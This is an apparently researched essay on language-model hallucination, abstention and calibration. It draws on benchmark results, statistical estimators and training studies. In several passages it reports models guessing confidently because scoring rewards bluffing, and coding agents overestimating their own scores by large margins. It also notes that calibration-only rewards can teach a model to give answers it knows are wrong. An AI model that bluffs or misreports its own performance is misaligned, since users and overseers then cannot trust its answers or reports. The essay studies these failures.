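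Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which uses a graded scale, could give partial credit, but its instructions suggested that an abstention might score lower than a fair answer with invented details. The paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the same rule in reverse, since a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (The paper's text gives 2 for that case, but its formula gives 3.)

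The argument explains current behaviour only to the extent that these scores influence training, which a survey of benchmarks cannot show. The Tülu result fits the argument well, because abstention fell at the stage that rewarded checkable answers, and such a reward is a marking scheme with c = 0. The argument also explains why telling a model not to guess may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model had evidently learned to guess under one marking scheme and kept guessing when the user asked it not to.

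### What caution costs

Changing how answers are marked would remove the reward for bluffing, but it would not help a model identify which of its answers are wrong. A model that is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones has to withhold many right answers to avoid a few mistakes. Yona and colleagues estimated how many right answers would be lost this way by simulating 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They made the confidence scores almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come only from poor separation, and had the simulated model abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, which they gradually raised.

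Out of every 100 questions, the model initially answered 75 correctly and 25 incorrectly. With an AUROC of 0.71, it had to abstain on 59 questions to cut its wrong answers to 5, which meant discarding 52% of its right answers and keeping 36. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28% of its right answers and kept 54. The loss became negligible, under 5%, only when the AUROC reached 0.95.

That is far above the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published studies. In one study of 30 combinations of model and task, the average was 0.79. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. With scores like these, a developer who wanted few errors would have had to accept a model that often withheld correct information.

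Whether that is worth it depends on c, the harm of a mistake relative to the benefit of a right answer. The model with the lower AUROC scores 75 − 25c if it answers everything and 36 − 5c if it cuts its errors to 5%, so the cautious policy wins only when c is above 1.95. At an AUROC of 0.85, the break-even point falls to about 1.05. A user might reasonably prefer the model that answers everything when looking up a film director's name, but not when calculating a dose for a dog.

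Yona and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2025 results from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models declined few questions and got many wrong. Those that made fewer mistakes declined more questions and also gave fewer right answers. No model came close to the ideal of answering nearly everything it knew and nothing else.

### The leading models in late 2026

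*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises guessing. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the test and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In the notation above, c is 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half.

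The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often the model answers when it should have abstained. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, with a high of 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on the original questions with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

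Carbon and Fable reached their scores in very different ways. The company reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon and an accuracy of 68% for Fable. The other figures in this table follow by arithmetic from those two and the net scores.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer or partial answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |
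| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |

(Carbon's row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable gave more right answers than any other model, but when it did not have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, whereas Carbon usually declined to answer. Roughly 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable's. Fable would score highest with c = 0, but Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half the credit for a right one.

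These results suggest that the AUROC range in the literature no longer describes the best models. In the simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 that could get 75% right by answering everything kept 54 right answers when it cut its errors to 5. Carbon kept about 59. Its confidence must therefore separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.85, unless it could have got well over 75% right by answering everything. Such a high score is possible but unlikely, since Fable left few questions unanswered and reached 68%. The inference is rough, because the questions differ and nobody has published what Carbon would have answered if forced to guess.

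Reasoning training evidently does not always make a model worse at admitting that it lacks a fact, since Carbon made such admissions at a high reasoning setting. But questions about obscure facts test something different from problems with a missing weight or an undefined operation, so Carbon's score does not show that models have stopped failing on unsolvable problems.

A low hallucination rate does not guarantee a high net score. The lowest rate on the revised set is 4%, for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon does not have one of the three highest net scores, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it had the top net score. The article also treats a score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from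 reliable, but a model that answered 54 questions correctly and abstained on the other 46 would get the same score without making a mistake.

Developers' own figures need even more caution. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that the company had changed the model's reported hallucination rate, initially 4.2%, on launch day. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points" and that the company had made fixes so the numbers represented its best estimate. Noise of that size is about as large as a rate near 4%.

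### Whether abstaining is a report or a policy

A sceptic can object that none of these rates measures self-knowledge. A model says "I don't know" when its confidence falls below a threshold set by training, the prompt or the developer. Its abstention rate therefore measures its willingness to answer as much as its awareness of what it doesn't know.

There is a good deal of evidence that models say they do not know when they do not. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1%. It almost never gave a wrong answer because it almost always declined questions it could not get right. Grok 4.20 held the record in March 2026. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that it was well behind the leading models in general ability. By April, Artificial Analysis listed a later version at 17%,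 while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy.

Developers' relative positions on the test have also changed. Anthropic's models led at its launch because they made few wrong guesses, while OpenAI's and xAI's models scored well mainly because of their accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's Fable had the highest accuracy but a hallucination rate of about 69%. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have lost self-knowledge while gaining so much other knowledge. The simpler explanation is a lower threshold for answering, whether or not anyone at the company chose it.

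Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question, describing when it should not answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, although their weights had not changed. The researchers doubt that this fixes what they call an inability to reason about uncertainty. But the extra abstentions were nearly as likely to be appropriate as the earlier ones, which could not have happened if the models were simply refusing more questions indiscriminately. At least some of the original failures therefore came from a tendency to answer rather than an inability to tell when to abstain.

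The objection is right about the rates, but self-knowledge can still be measured. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting how many right answers a model keeps at every level of error, instead of reporting a single point. Changing a model's policy only moves it along this curve. If a new model keeps more right answers than the old one at the same error rate, it is better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't, or it knows more.

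An abstention can follow a policy and still be a true or false report. A lawyer may advise a witness to say "I don't recall" unless she is certain, but each of her answers is still true or false. Similarly, a threshold influences when a model says "I don't know" but doesn't determine whether it knows. When MiniCPM5-1B says it doesn't know, that is probably true most of the time, because it knows so little. The same blanket policy in Fable would produce many false statements.

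An experimenter can check whether a model's "I don't know" is true by asking for a best guess after every abstention. If the guesses are hardly ever right, the statement was generally true, but if 90% of them are right, the model was declining to share what it knew. The experiment with GPT-4o and three other models came close to this design, because the models had to answer every question before they could abstain. Their confidence in the first round predicted their later abstentions, so the abstentions carried information about the models' own states as well as reflecting the threshold.

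The difficult cases lie in between. A model that is 60% sure of 1931, but answers only when it is at least 75% sure, will say "I don't know" even though its guess would be right more often than wrong. By the ordinary standard for knowledge the statement is true, since a person who is 60% sure of a date does not know it. But the visitor has lost an answer she might have wanted, and she can't tell whether the model was 60% sure or had no idea. If she set the threshold herself, she knows that "I don't know" means the model's confidence is below 75%. The statement is then a form of graded report, and she can test it against the model's record like any other.

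## Whether ignorance that a model cannot locate can be estimated

A confidence threshold makes a model decline questions when its confidence is low. It does not help with the wrong date in line 12 of the local history page, because the model overlooked that date and registered no uncertainty about it. The model can only add its general warning that it may be missing something. An estimate of how many errors remain would be more useful to a reader, and statisticians can estimate the size of a set whose members nobody has seen.

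One of these methods suits the page itself. Suppose Anna and Ben proofread it separately. Anna finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Ben caught 10 of Anna's 20, so he seems to catch about half of the errors, and his 15 suggest a total of about 30. Together they have found 25 different errors, which leaves about five that neither has seen. The mathematician George Pólya described this calculation in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). The estimate assumes that the two readers miss errors independently. Two runs of the same model would tend to miss the same errors, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Two different models might have the same problem, since the same subjects tend to be hard for different models.

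### Good–Turing estimation

Another method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only one observer. Good credited the central idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose the museum logs the topics of 200 questions that visitors put to its chatbot. Some topics come up again and again, but 30 of them come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next question raises a topic not yet in the log is the share of questions whose topic appears only once:

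30 / 200 = 15%.

To see why, we can take one question out of the log and treat it as a new arrival. Its topic is new only if no other question in the log shares it, so the question must be one of the 30. Repeating this for every question gives 30 new topics in 200 arrivals.

A model can now replace the vague remark "There are topics I have not met" with "About 15% of the next questions will be on topics I have not met." This still names no topic, but it can turn out to be wrong. If 40 of the next 100 questions raise new topics, the estimate was much too low. The 15% is a share of questions, so it does not show how many topics are missing. It could come from 20 fairly popular topics or 2,000 rare ones.

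The estimate assumes that questions are independent draws from an unchanging mix of visitors. If the log covers tourists in August and the next visitors are a school class studying steel, the 15% no longer applies, and no one could tell this from the log. Even if the assumption holds, an estimate from 200 questions can easily be off by several percentage points. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions.

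### A theorem about invented facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used Good–Turing estimation to predict how often a language model will invent facts. They imagine a model trained on n documents from a world that does not change. Each document contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. The facts are arbitrary, so nobody could infer one from the others. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by n. By the Good–Turing argument, M is roughly the chance that the next document would state a fact missing from the training data.

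In this theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability. This definition does not depend on how much confidence the model expresses in those statements. Pre-training pushes models towards this kind of calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text.

Real text continually includes facts that were not in the model's training data, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to statements it has not seen. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false. For example, of the thousands of possible statements about what Wilkins had for lunch on Tuesday, only one is true. Nearly all of the probability given to unseen statements therefore goes to false ones.

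The exact result is a lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from calibration, and r is an upper limit on the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. The last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model learned from a million documents, M is 20%, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact. For 99% certainty (δ = 0.01), the last two terms come to about 0.03 and 0.6 percentage points, so at least 19% of what the model generates will be false.

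The bound covers only facts that a model could not work out. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, since rules determine the answers. It also gives little reason to expect invented titles of academic articles, because most articles are mentioned many times and so add little to M. The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion, as Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can reduce hallucination through later training, though this makes the model less calibrated in this sense. The theorem also does not apply to a model whose stated confidence is calibrated if the model says that it doesn't know what Wilkins had for lunch.

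In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They consider a test in which a model judges a mix of true statements and random errors in equal numbers, and counts as judging a statement true if it gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least twice its error rate on this test, minus some small corrections. No method of judging statements works well on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a very poor predictor of text.

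Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that calibration is not the real cause of hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that were not in its training data, and they keep the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If false statements far outnumber facts, a new statement from the model is almost certainly false, whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on one. Giving up calibration therefore does not prevent hallucination unless the model also stops going beyond its training data. If facts are outnumbered by a million to one, their bound implies with 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

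Das and Srivastava's experiment provides only weak support. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new outputs closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. The assumption about unseen statements also excludes any model that can reason about which of them are likely. For example, the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 were new statements, and a proof checker accepted many of the proofs.

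Where the assumptions hold, these theorems support a numerical estimate of error, such as "About a fifth of the birthdays I give will be wrong", though nobody can say which ones. The model cannot calculate this itself, because the calculation requires counting the facts that appear once in the training data. Developers rarely release that data, and a model cannot look through it.

### Estimating what a model has not shown

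The same statistics can test the claim "I understand more than I can show", if "understand" means something that can be counted. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted the theorems and diseases that nine models named. They asked the models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the names against reference works such as Wikipedia and a medical database, merged different names for the same item, and recorded how often each item appeared. They then used the rare items to estimate how many new items would appear in 100 times as many queries.

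ChatGPT-4o named 702 different theorems, and the researchers estimated its total at 1,189. The older ChatGPT-3.5 named more, 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064, because fewer of its theorems were rare. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases out of an estimated 7,564.

This makes the claim falsifiable. If ChatGPT-4o claims to know theorems it has not named, and three million further queries produce no new ones, the claim is false. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for diseases was 763, exactly the number it had already named, so by this method there were no more to find.

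Across all of Li and colleagues' counts of mathematical and medical knowledge, models had expressed between 19% and 100% of their estimated total. For theorems, seven of the nine models had named more than half. The theorem figures do not fit the paper's summary that models typically express only 20 to 50% of what they know.

The estimated totals are also less secure than the method's success in testing suggests. Li and colleagues hid part of their data and accurately predicted how many new theorems it contained. But the hidden part was at most three times as large as the part they used, while the published totals rely on extrapolating by a factor of 100. The basic formula adds and subtracts the numbers of items seen once, twice, three times and so on, with weights that become enormous when extrapolating this far. The researchers used a smoothed version to control the weights, but in a typical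 setting it still adds about 8 for every item seen once, subtracts about 26 for every item seen twice, and adds about 52 for every item seen three times. A small change in these counts can therefore greatly change the total. Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 partly because the estimates stopped growing much at around 80. But the smoothed weights level off whatever the data, so this slowdown is poor evidence that the models had nearly run out of theorems.

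The totals also depend on how the researchers query the model. Clearer instructions and a higher temperature produced more theorems. Asking a model how many theorems it knows doesn't help, because models give inconsistent or exaggerated answers. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

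In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge of particular facts. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured how often various scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one. One score came from a probe of the model's internal activity, and the others used only its output probabilities.

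One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The output probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

Across all the questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This share fell to 7.2% when the count included only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

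The researchers trained the probe on different facts to guard against the possibility that the knowledge was in the probe rather than the model. The right answers in its training examples were the model's own first choices, so a probe that had only learned to favour answers the model was likely to give would have ranked low the right answers that the model had failed to give. However, the result shows recognition rather than recall, because someone had to supply the answer first.

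By this standard, "I know this, but I can't produce it" is false if the model's internal activity ranks any wrong answer above the right one. The models failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts on 56% of the questions, and the claim would have been true for only about one in six of those failures. Even when true, it would have been of little use. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%, though accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The experiment did not test whether a model can tell which questions it knows the answer to but fails to answer correctly, and a model that made the claim after every failure would usually be wrong.

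### Errors that carry no warning

General admissions of ignorance matter most for confident errors, because no sign of doubt marks them. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors on questions that the model could answer. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts, then asked the same question with different wording around it. Llama 3.1 8B had answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

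The models erred in this way on between 3% and 14% of the questions they knew, depending on the model, the questions and the wording. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, which the researchers calculated from output probabilities or from the variation among repeated answers, not from the models' own statements. High-certainty errors were therefore at most a few in every hundred answers to questions that the models knew.

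The same confident errors tended to recur when the wording changed. In one comparison with Mistral 7B, the sets of confident errors made under two different wordings overlapped by 41% on average, against 14% for sets of the same size drawn at random from the model's errors. Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general. These cases also complicate the view of Yona and colleagues that only more knowledge can fix confident errors, because these models already had the knowledge and failed to use it.

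The wording of answers can also hide errors. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to a general knowledge test were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama 3.1 models. The rate also varied with the language, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin for GPT-4o. On that test, GPT-4o could truthfully have said, "About one in seven of my strongly worded answers is wrong," but someone had to grade the answers to find that number.

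### Forecasting a total without finding the errors

Someone can estimate how many answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Suppose an audit finds mistakes in one in ten of a museum's labels, and the museum then prints 100 more in the same way. The curator can forecast about ten mistakes among the new labels, even though her best guess about each one is that it is correct and she has no reason to check one before another.

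The expected number of errors is the sum of the individual chances of error, so only their average matters. To find the errors, she would need some labels to look riskier than others. A model can be calibrated, and so provide the average, without discriminating between riskier and safer answers, as with the invented Model A, which gave the same confidence for every answer. For the same reason, the author in the preface paradox can believe each statement in his book and still expect mistakes.

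In principle, then, a model could forecast its total score even if it could not identify any of its errors. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes a prompt that elicits such a forecast by showing a model ten questions together and asking how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10.

Current coding agents are poor at forecasts of this kind. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents estimated their own scores on large programming tasks without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated its score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50%. On one task, two models recognised that the work had gone badly and estimated about 70%, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

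As with the invented Model C, a user could subtract the average excess from every estimate by Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. But the estimates had little correlation with the real scores, so the correction would not show which programs to reject.

Another way to forecast a model's score is to add up its confidence in each of its answers, but any inflation in those figures carries over to the total. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured this inflation by asking models for their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented them as a user's. Inflation like this would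 help to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's probabilities implied that it would resolve 54 conjectures when it resolved nine.

### A new subject and a missing concept

All these estimates depend on a known population and a fixed way of sampling from it. The museum's 15% applies to questions from visitors like those in the log, and the audit applies to labels printed in the same way as those it checked. Kalai and Vempala assume a world that does not change, and Li and colleagues repeatedly give the same model the same request. If the subject changes, the old rate is evidence about the new cases only if there is some reason to think they are similar to the old ones.

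Training a model to predict what it knows doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the predictions of a model trained on trivia questions failed on a new task. Training on that task too is a remedy, but it requires knowing beforehand what the tasks will be. Newer models may handle a change of subject better, but no model can learn its error rate on a new population of questions from the old population alone.

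A user can at least find out afterwards that the population has changed. If the museum expects about 15 new topics in the next 100 questions and gets 40, the curator has good evidence that the visitors are different. She can start a new log and make a new estimate.

A missing concept is a harder problem, because Good–Turing estimation assumes that the observer can recognise something new. Suppose a naturalist catching moths cannot tell a rare species from a similar common one. She records the rare moth as another example of the common species, so it never appears in her notes as a species seen once. Her estimate of what remains unseen is then too low, and catching more of the rare moths will not correct it. Similarly, if the museum logs every technical question under "engineering", a question about a new kind of metal fatigue will not count as a new topic.

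Li and colleagues meet this limit in mathematics. They could count theorems because theorems have names and reference works list them. They point out that proof techniques are much harder to count, because a machine has difficulty identifying which techniques a proof uses or deciding when two are the same. Ideas that nobody has had yet are harder still, since no reference work lists them and no sample contains them. A model that writes "There is something here that I do not grasp" about a difficult proof may be right, but neither it nor anyone else can quantify what it does not grasp.

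## Whether training yields honest reports or an imitation of them

If only half of the answers a model marks "90%" are right, its developer can train it to write lower figures. The new figures may match the model's accuracy even if the model has learned only how a well-calibrated speaker talks. Lin and colleagues, who raised this worry in 2022, call a model honest if it can put into words everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. A calibrated model can fail that standard by copying a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

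Suppose a local historian dates bridges, and the dates she gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model trained on her notes could repeat her dates and percentages. It would be as well calibrated as she is, but if it dated a bridge to 1931 with 70% confidence, that figure would reflect her doubt rather than its own.

Researchers could look for such copying on questions where the model and the historian differ. If the model's answers about a bridge vary widely from one attempt to the next, an honest figure should be low even where hers is high. They could also ask about chemistry, for which her notes on bridges contain no percentages. The most direct test is to change what the model has stored, for example by fine-tuning it on a newspaper report that gives a bridge's opening date but doesn't mention confidence. An honest model's figure for that bridge should then rise while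 its figures for other bridges stay the same, whereas a model copying the historian would still write "70%".

Lin and colleagues had some evidence that GPT-3 was doing more than copying. To check whether it had merely learned that sums with large numbers are hard, they trained a simple statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. On multiplication and division, the simple model's Brier score was 0.177, against 0.127 for GPT-3's stated confidence (lower is better). On questions with several right answers, the two were almost level, at 0.297 and 0.290. GPT-3 also did nearly as well with 50 examples in its prompt as it did after fine-tuning, which suggests that it already had some of the information it needed. However, it seemed to write a particular percentage only if that exact number had appeared in its training examples.

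### A reward for accurate confidence

Lin and colleagues had to work out a confidence label for every training example. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this. The model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from it. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

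reward = y − (q − y)².

Suppose that 1931 has a 70% chance of being right. The model could state various levels of confidence in it:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Stating 70% pays best, as it does under the Brier score alone. More generally, if the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

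p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating p as the confidence therefore gives an expected score of p², so the model also scores best by giving its most likely answer. If 1928 has a 30% chance of being correct, the highest expected score for that answer is 0.09.

Without the reward for correctness, a model could score better by giving an answer it knew was wrong. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly gave 1931 a 70% chance would expect to lose 0.21, but it would lose nothing by answering "the year 3050" with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that methods which reward only calibration can teach models to do this. Some other proper scoring rules would create the same incentive even with the reward for correctness. A logarithmic penalty, for example, has no upper limit. Under that penalty, a model whose best answer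 had a 50% chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas an answer that was certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0.

The proof takes the chance of being right as given. But the bridge either opened in 1931 or did not, so the 70% has to come from the model's limited information. In practice, the model can learn from the reward how often it is right on questions it treats as similar. The scoring program compares the model's figure with the answer key and does not examine the model's internal state. A model that judged difficulty from a question's wording would earn the same reward as one that relied on its memory, if its figures were equally accurate, so the proof does not show that training will produce an honest model.

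### Calibration on new subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts in two different paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, including both, one or neither of the relevant two. Replacing the usual reward with the new one reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.1%. The model could have achieved much of this large improvement by checking the prompt for a missing paragraph, as any careful reader could, rather than by examining its own state.

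The results on new subjects are harder to explain that way. On six other datasets, which included trivia, mathematics and science, the calibration error was 0.21 with the new reward, compared with 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.40 before any of this training. Training on mathematics also cut the error on other subjects from 0.45 to 0.25.

For comparison, the team trained separate copies of the base model to judge whether answers from the model with the usual reward were right. On new subjects, the better of these judges had a Brier score of 0.27, against 0.21 for the model that reported its own confidence. But that model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a figure. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its score worsened to 0.26, close to the judge's. Its advantage on new subjects therefore came largely from reasoning about the answer in writing, which another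 model might also do.

The new reward also made the model's confidence figures more consistent with each other. On HotpotQA, the trained model's confidences in its different answers to a question added up to about 100%, as coherent degrees of belief would. On other datasets the total still exceeded 100%, but by less than with the usual reward. The model therefore came closer to having something like credences on the subject it trained on than on new subjects.

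### Matching a model's own variation

A calibration reward trains a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy rather than to its internal confidence, which is what faithfulness requires. The two goals conflict whenever a model makes the same mistake every time. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that methods for improving calibration can reduce faithfulness.

Researchers tried to improve faithfulness with prompts alone. They had one language model write instructions for other models to reflect on how sure they were and show it in their wording. To score a response, the researchers split it into claims, and a judge model rated how decisively each was worded, from 0 to 1. They also sampled 20 more responses and calculated how far these supported each claim. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between the decisiveness and support scores.

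The response "The bridge is made of steel and possibly opened in 1931" makes two claims. If the claim about steel scores 1 for both decisiveness and support, and the claim about the date scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.7 for support, the gaps are 0 and 0.2. The average gap is 0.1, so the response scores 0.9.

Across 14 models and 10 datasets, the prompts raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and people preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. The prompts did not change any weights, so the models must already have had some information about where to hedge. The judge model adds some noise, since its ratings of decisiveness correlated with people's at only about 0.67.

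Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, then tried training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, models wrote several responses to each question and gave a confidence figure for every sentence. The training mainly rewarded figures that matched how consistent the model's answers were, with smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and format.

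The new element was a second judgement. The model also had to predict what share of its own confidence figures were faithful. If a response was more faithful than average for its group, the training multiplied the credit it got for faithfulness by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If 80% of the figures were faithful and the model predicted 50%, Z would be 0.91 and the multiplier 1.91. A perfect prediction would make the multiplier 2. The table shows average faithfulness over ten datasets, where 1 is perfect.

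| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Training without the second judgement | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Training with the second judgement | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The MetaFaith prompts lowered accuracy by three or four percentage points, but training with the second judgement did not. GPT-5 scored 0.61 even with a MetaFaith prompt.

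This method transferred better than any other here. The training used only 2,000 questions from one factual dataset, yet both models scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on every dataset, including competition mathematics. When the researchers trained on mathematical word problems instead, the averages were 0.80 and 0.81.

A model could cheat on this measure by always giving the same answer and claiming to be certain. That evidently did not happen on the factual questions, where the trained model's confidence figures matched its consistency at low levels as well as high ones. It is less clear that the second judgement caused the gains, because the multiplier also gives faithful responses up to twice the usual weight, which might help even if the model's predictions about itself were useless.

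The model may also have learned which kinds of question make its answers vary, without detecting anything in its internal state. To test this, researchers could train a second model to predict the variation in the first model's answers and see whether it predicts it equally well. A separate Gemini model worded the final hedges, turning the trained model's figures into phrases such as "I think".

### A failed experiment and its rescue

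*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a simpler kind of training that failed at first. Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of a set of trivia questions but got only 57% of them right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.805 for a probe of its internal activity. The training was meant to make the model's reports reflect the information the probe picked up.

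Cacioli registered the procedure and a rule for deciding whether to continue in advance. Gemma answered 2,000 questions ten times each, and the number of right answers determined a confidence target between 5% and 95% for each question. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by the target. The plan was to keep only questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

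This filter removed 893 questions and nearly all of the low targets, so Gemma was trained on little except "95%" and learned to write that. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, and the registered rule required stopping.

Cacioli then put the discarded questions back and trained the model again, and the AUROC on new trivia questions was 0.774. This second attempt was not part of the registered plan, so the result needs replication, but it included a control. Cacioli trained another copy of Gemma on the same answers and confidence targets, with the targets shuffled among the questions. This copy, which is close to a pure imitator, memorised its examples equally well, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501. The properly trained copy had therefore learned more than what confidence reports usually look like.

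The trained model was still poorly calibrated. It gave almost no confidence levels except "5%" and "95%", and it was right on 22% of the questions it marked 5% and 77% of those it marked 95%. Its reports also transferred weakly to a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, where the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on that test rose from 54% to 77%, perhaps because the training had changed the format of the answers, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

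The target that Cacioli calls self-consistency counts right answers rather than matching ones. If Gemma gave the same wrong date ten times, its target was 5%, but a faithful report would have been close to 100%. The experiment therefore taught Gemma to predict its accuracy, and the scores do not measure whether its reports agree with its intrinsic uncertainty.

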